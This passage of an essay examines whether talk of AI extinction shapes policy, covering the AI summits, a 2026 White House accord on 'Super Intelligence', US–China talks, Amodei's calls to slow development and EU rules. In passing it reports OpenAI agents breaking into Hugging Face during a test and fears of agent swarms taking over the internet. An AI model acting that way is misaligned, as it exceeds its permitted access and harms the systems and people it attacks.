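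These grants rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but little else. Foundations take months to make decisions, so some of the money may reflect priorities from before the statement. ChatGPT had also made donors more interested in AI questions of all kinds. The groups might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and there is no way to check.

Political meetings provide better evidence for the critics. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that international bodies were already dealing with those harms. It makes sense for a summit of governments to concentrate on dangers that cross borders, but spending most of the event on extinction left ministers less time there for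 anything else.

Public opinion may not restrain politicians much in this area. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when voters don't consider an issue important, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. If so, Hoes and Gilardi's reassuring results about readers may not apply to governments. A few officials who take Hubinger's estimate seriously, or a few lobbyists who dismiss it, could change an agenda while most voters went on worrying about their jobs.

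Warnings about extinction can also help campaigns that have little to do with extinction. Big Technology reports that American politicians used the September warnings to call for hearings and pauses, and says pauses in building data centres may follow. People who live near a proposed data centre have usually objected to its noise or its demand for water and electricity. Lennard fears that talk of the apocalypse makes the public forget about data centres, but it may give their opponents powerful new allies who want construction stopped for a different reason.

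## Which policies and uses of AI get attention

Most claims that framing shapes AI policy are hard to establish because they depend on what would have happened under a different framing. If residents who fear extinction stop a data centre, that fear may have changed the decision, but they might have won without it. Similarly, a critic who sees politicians discuss superintelligence and neglect software used in hiring may conclude that the discussion caused the neglect. To show this, the critic would need to know what the politicians would have done if they had been discussing something else.

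Framing could influence decisions by determining which problems officials discuss, or by making one remedy look obvious when they do. It could also have no influence. Politicians often choose a policy for other reasons and then describe it in whatever language is popular, so the language and the policy can change together even though neither causes the other.

The language of the debate changed. In a January essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that people had then turned to AI's opportunities and ignored many of its threats. He called the swing unfortunate because he believed real danger was considerably closer in 2026 than in 2023. Governments held a series of AI summits over the same years, so the summits are a good place to look for effects of this change.

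### Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

The British government convened the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Countries there agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which begins with AI's opportunities and mentions human rights and sustainable development, but mainly addresses the harm frontier models could do, including catastrophic harm. Britain also set up an institute to test such models.

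A smaller summit in Seoul followed in 2024. Governments met again in Paris in February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, which no longer had "safety" in its title. The joint text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories, along with the European Union and the African Union, though other reports give a higher number. The United States and Britain refused to sign. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*, some participants also launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI to connect public and private projects and reduce inequalities in access to technology.

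India called the New Delhi meeting of February 2026 the AI Impact Summit. The summit's declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras", including wider access to AI resources, trusted systems, economic growth, science and training (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The first reports listed 88 endorsers, including the United States, China and Britain, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) lists 91. The declaration's principles are voluntary (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 2026).

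| Summit | Declared aim | Main results | Legal duties for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Safe development of the most capable models | A declaration on risks and a British testing institute | None |
| Paris, 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | A statement without the US or Britain, and an incubator for public-interest AI | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Spreading AI's benefits | A declaration with about 90 endorsers, and investment pledges | None |

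*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading benefits. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made the hazards less theoretical. But the focus did shift, and the results shifted with it, from an institute that tests models to an incubator that supports useful ones. Critics of extinction talk would predict this change.

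Other explanations would predict the same thing. Each host chose an agenda that suited it, and India wanted to present itself as a counterweight to the United States and China. The United States elected a new president between Bletchley and Paris. Any of these could have changed both a summit's title and its outcome, and three summits with three hosts are too few to separate the causes. The American government's record also suggests that the subject of a text is a limited guide to whether a government will support it. The United States refused to sign a statement about inclusive AI in 2025 but endorsed a declaration about sharing AI's benefits a year later.

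Speeches at the summits probably mattered less than the press coverage suggests. The Council of the EU's copy of the Paris summit statement (2025) is dated 7 February, three days before the summit opened, so officials had settled most of the wording before anyone gave a speech.

The summits' focus moved from catastrophe in 2023 to sharing AI's benefits in 2026, but governments accepted no legal duties at either. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that some people had hoped the New Delhi summit would help middle powers influence AI, but left with mixed feelings because the week produced more investment than binding commitments. All three summits dealt only with civil uses of AI and left out military ones.

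### Measures named after superintelligence

An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells American federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A benefits office's program for sorting letters could therefore be labelled super intelligent without any improvement in what it does. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the American government, already uses the abbreviation in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and explains that SI is what people commonly call AI.

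On the same day President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord mostly concerns models that exist now. It has four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for abilities that would help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and keeps them from hacking other systems.
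2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets any faults fixed.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that someone acts on them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The government does not appoint a common auditor, and there is no standard test for models, so two companies could both pass after very different examinations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as letting companies press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

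Officials and companies made the promises more specific on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to announce by then how they would stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review their compliance. The dates are an improvement because anyone can check in January whether a company has an auditor. But a company that misses them faces no legal penalty, and an auditor who finds something alarming reports it to the company's own board.

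The agreement with China is looser still. In late September the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), along with a plan for a channel between them (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, later said the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and alert each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). An alert would be useful if a swarm of agents escaped in one country and attacked the other, because the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

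Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks contains this agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi asked for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

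"Involved" could mean very little, since an officer who approves a list of targets in four seconds is involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He also wants researchers to work out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. His worry is closer to gradual disempowerment than to superintelligence, although it appeared in coverage of an agreement about "SI".

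The American government used binding rules to compete with China in the same week that the two countries cooperated verbally. Three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US commerce department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Such restrictions are part of a long effort to keep the American lead in AI.

People who use the word "superintelligence" also disagree completely about what to do, so the word can't be what decides their policies. Trump told the Shenzhen audience that the technology was "almost completely good", and he opposes international regulation that would control or stifle it. In response to an essay on superintelligence by Alexandr Wang of Meta, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

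### Whether the calls to slow down slow anything

The accord came three weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning, but the warning may not have prompted it, because the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere came before both. The signatories promised to stop their models from hacking other systems, which directly addresses those break-ins. A government could have asked for that promise without thinking about extinction. Amodei also cited the Hugging Face incident when he called for a slowdown.

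In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He writes that Anthropic has always sought "a middle way" between not building the technology and building it recklessly. This middle way is a route to very powerful AI, and has little in common with the intermediate futures that Aguirre or Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

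The essay proposes three steps, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access to their systems that employees have, so they could examine models during training and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where necessary. Finally, democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate, which Amodei admits would be much harder.

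Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This could be valuable, because an outsider with access to OpenAI's July test might have noticed the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI missed. But access doesn't give evaluators the authority to delay a model, so the only step companies have adopted doesn't by itself slow AI development.

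Amodei is asking AI companies to slow model development, not to stop training models, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would not have prevented the July attack, which began in an internal test. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and each new capability helps justify a higher price.

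Amodei argues for acting through companies partly because politics is slow. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison is fair to most legislatures. It also favours voluntary measures, which companies can design for themselves, although Amodei wants governments to be able to intervene when a model presents significant risks.

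In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for AI laws alongside the steps Anthropic has already taken. He argues that careful training, inspection and a willingness to hold back a model can all change the odds of disaster, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes the five elements Amodei wants in any law as a minimum, and notes that Amodei opposes broad "preemption", in which a federal law would cancel the states' own rules.

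thezvi's main complaint is that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that competence and moderate caution will make the risks very small. He accepts that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. He is less sure about Anthropic's "race to the top", the strategy of competing on safety so that rivals copy its practices. Amodei gives an example of how it works: he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. thezvi thinks this is clever, but Anthropic also has to stay near the front of the race to superintelligence for anyone to copy it, which encourages the others to run faster.

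### Rules for ordinary uses

Legislators have also written rules for how employers use AI. California has banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone entirely to AI. The ban applies however capable the software is, so it would matter in a future where AI spreads slowly and in one where people gradually lose control. It has the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor see in any rule that requires a person to approve what a machine does. A manager who approves 40 dismissals in a morning hasn't really decided any of them. Still, the worker knows that a person is answerable for the decision, unlike the patient in the story of the refused biopsy.

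The European Union provides the best apparent case of crowding out. Its AI Act puts duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets credit, and on AI in products such as medical devices. The duties for most of these uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for products a year later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A job applicant whom software rejects unfairly therefore has to wait another 16 months for protection. The European Commission still gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots, on schedule in August 2026.

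Practical and commercial pressures could explain why the rules on powerful models fared better than the high-risk rules, which cover uses such as screening job applicants, though a critic could point to fear of superintelligence. The technical standards that companies need to comply with the high-risk rules were late, while the rules on general-purpose models already had a code of practice. The general-purpose rules also apply to a small number of developers, whereas the high-risk rules apply to employers, banks, schools and hospitals across Europe. Businesses complained about the cost, and European leaders worried that their companies were falling behind American and Chinese ones.

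The timing doesn't fit the critic's explanation well either. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, ten months before the surge in news about extinction, when, according to Amodei, people preferred to talk about opportunity. If framing had anything to do with the delay, it was more likely framing about competitiveness than about extinction. The same law also banned AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material starting in December 2026, which suggests that legislators had not lost interest in present harms.

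Minutes and drafts from the negotiations could show whether anyone argued that officials should deal with frontier models first. Without such evidence, the late standards and the cost are enough to explain the delay.

| Measure | Who has to do something | What they have to do | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies, by choice | Set up internal controls, an outside audit and a board committee | No legal penalty |
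| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Talk, and warn each other of serious incidents | No legal penalty |
| Evaluators with employee-level access | Anthropic and OpenAI, by choice | Let outsiders examine their work | Bad publicity |
| California's ban | Employers | Have a person take part in any decision to fire someone | They break the law |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Developers | Document their models, and manage the risks of the most capable | Fines |
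| EU rules on high-risk uses | Companies that supply or use the systems | Manage risks and allow human oversight | Fines, once the duties start |

Presidents have attended the signing of the measures with "superintelligence" in their names, but these measures are not legally binding. The binding measures deal with ordinary uses of AI or with general-purpose models as a class. This is good evidence against the idea that extinction talk has captured legislation, and quite good evidence for the complaint, made by Kayser-Bril among others, that such talk is easily combined with voluntary rules.

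Geography explains the pattern at least as well. The Trump administration prefers voluntary rules for nearly everything to do with AI. The European Union and California regulate both ordinary uses of AI and powerful models, and California passed a law on frontier models in 2025. A government's general attitude to regulation seems to be a better guide to what it will do than its view of superintelligence.

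### Money and attention for useful AI

Critics also say that talk of superintelligence draws money and attention away from uses that would help people soon. This complaint only partly applies to health, since nearly everyone who promotes powerful AI mentions medicine. Amodei opens his September essay with his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. The work needed to get a good program into use with patients receives less attention. An example is replacing the scan archive that kept the hospital discussed earlier from using software it could otherwise have bought.

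Education has had presidential attention. In 2025 Trump signed an order to teach young Americans about AI and set up a task force on it. In the White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025), Google promises $1 billion for education and job training in the United States. This is a large sum for an ordinary use, from a company that is also trying to build the most capable models. But a company that gives schools its AI products gains future customers, and the White House justified the policy partly by the need for "global dominance", which is the language of the AI race.

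For poorer countries, the World Bank has promoted "small AI", its term for affordable systems that do a particular job and run on everyday devices such as phones. A typical example would be a program that recognises a crop disease from a photograph without an internet connection. Small AI resembles Aguirre's idea of a safe tool, although the bank's concern is cost and access. The bank's support for it shows that a large international institution can give attention to modest uses while others argue about superintelligence. Developers often train small models with the help of enormous ones, so a cap on the largest models could slow some small AI as well.

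In New Delhi, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the country had secured more than $250 billion in commitments to invest in infrastructure, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). That is 250 times Google's pledge for American education, but the comparison is nearly meaningless because the total doesn't show how much computing power a clinic or a benefits office will get. A new data centre might be used to run a diagnostic program for rural clinics, write advertisements, or train a rival to the best American models. Both figures are also pledges, and the people who announced them wanted them to sound impressive.

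To test whether talk of extinction reduces funding for uses of AI such as public health, researchers would have to track actual spending, not just pledges, over several years and compare countries where extinction dominated the news with countries where it did not. Even then, a fall in spending might have a commercial cause. Software companies pay well for AI that writes code, and a computer can check whether the code works. A health ministry in a poor country has less money and may need years to find out whether a program improved anyone's health.

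### One choice in three futures

Framing could still matter a great deal if it determines which futures a decision-maker considers. The following example and its numbers are invented. A minister has enough money and parliamentary time for one of three policies: a cap on the computing power companies may use to train a model, a fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI, or a law that makes companies report serious AI incidents and pay for the resulting harm. Her advisers score each policy in three futures. Higher scores are better, and 0 means the policy makes no difference.

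| Policy | Slow spread | Gradual loss of control | Rapid superintelligence | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | −2 | 1 | 8 | −2 |
| Worker fund | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident reporting with liability | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The cap scores −2 under slow spread because it delays useful products without preventing a disaster. The fund scores 0 under rapid superintelligence because retraining money doesn't help if nobody controls the machines.

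If the minister has heard only about superintelligence, she looks only at that column and chooses the cap, which scores 8, while the other two options score 4 and 0. If she has heard only that AI is like electricity, she looks at the slow-spread column and chooses the fund. Her choice changes even though the scores are the same and nobody has lied to her.

Now suppose she considers all three futures and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. She multiplies each score by the probability of that future and adds up the results:

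- Compute cap: 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 0.9
- Worker fund: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.7
- Incident reporting: 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.5

The fund has the highest average score, 0.2 points above incident reporting. Incident reporting is the most robust of the three policies because it has the best worst case, never scoring below 3. A cautious minister who distrusts her probabilities might well prefer it. People with very different expectations also tend to like it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a duty to report accidents as part of their case for resilience, and Aguirre wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems.

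The choice depends on how likely she thinks rapid superintelligence is. If the other two futures keep their ratio of five to three, the fund is best when that probability is below about 24%, reporting is best between about 24% and 52%, and the cap is best above that. On these scores, people who disagree about the policy could settle it by agreeing on a forecast.

The scores may be the problem. A minister who thinks that rapid superintelligence could end humanity won't accept that preventing it is worth only 8 when helping workers through a slow transition is worth 5. If she raises the cap's score in that future to 100 and leaves the probabilities and other scores unchanged, the cap's average becomes 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 19.3. The cap now easily beats the fund, and would continue to do so until the chance of rapid superintelligence fell to about 5%.

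Incident reporting still looks safest under the worst-case rule after the change, because it never scores below 3. But the minister could instead judge each policy by regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best policy for the future that actually arrives. With the original scores, her greatest possible regret is 7 for the cap, 8 for the fund and 4 for reporting, so reporting is again the cautious choice. With the cap at 100, the greatest regret rises to 96 for reporting but stays at 7 for the cap, which becomes the cautious choice. Whether a policy counts as robust therefore depends on which sensible definition she uses.

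One could object that the change was unfair to reporting. If reporting achieves half as much as the cap when superintelligence is worth 8, perhaps it should also achieve half as much when superintelligence is worth 100. Its score would then be 50 and its average 12.7, which is much closer to the cap's average but still lower. The cap might also fail, for instance because a rival country ignored it. With only a 20% chance of success, the cap's score of 100 would fall to 20 and its average to 3.3, below reporting's. The cap would need more than a 67% chance of success to stay ahead of reporting.

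So two ministers could agree on every probability and still choose different policies, because one thinks much more is at stake. Someone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic about future lives would put the stakes far above 100, and almost no forecast would change their mind. Someone who counts only people alive today might choose a much smaller number. More news coverage of hospitals or killer robots could lead either minister to notice a column she had ignored, but she would still have to decide what number to write in it.
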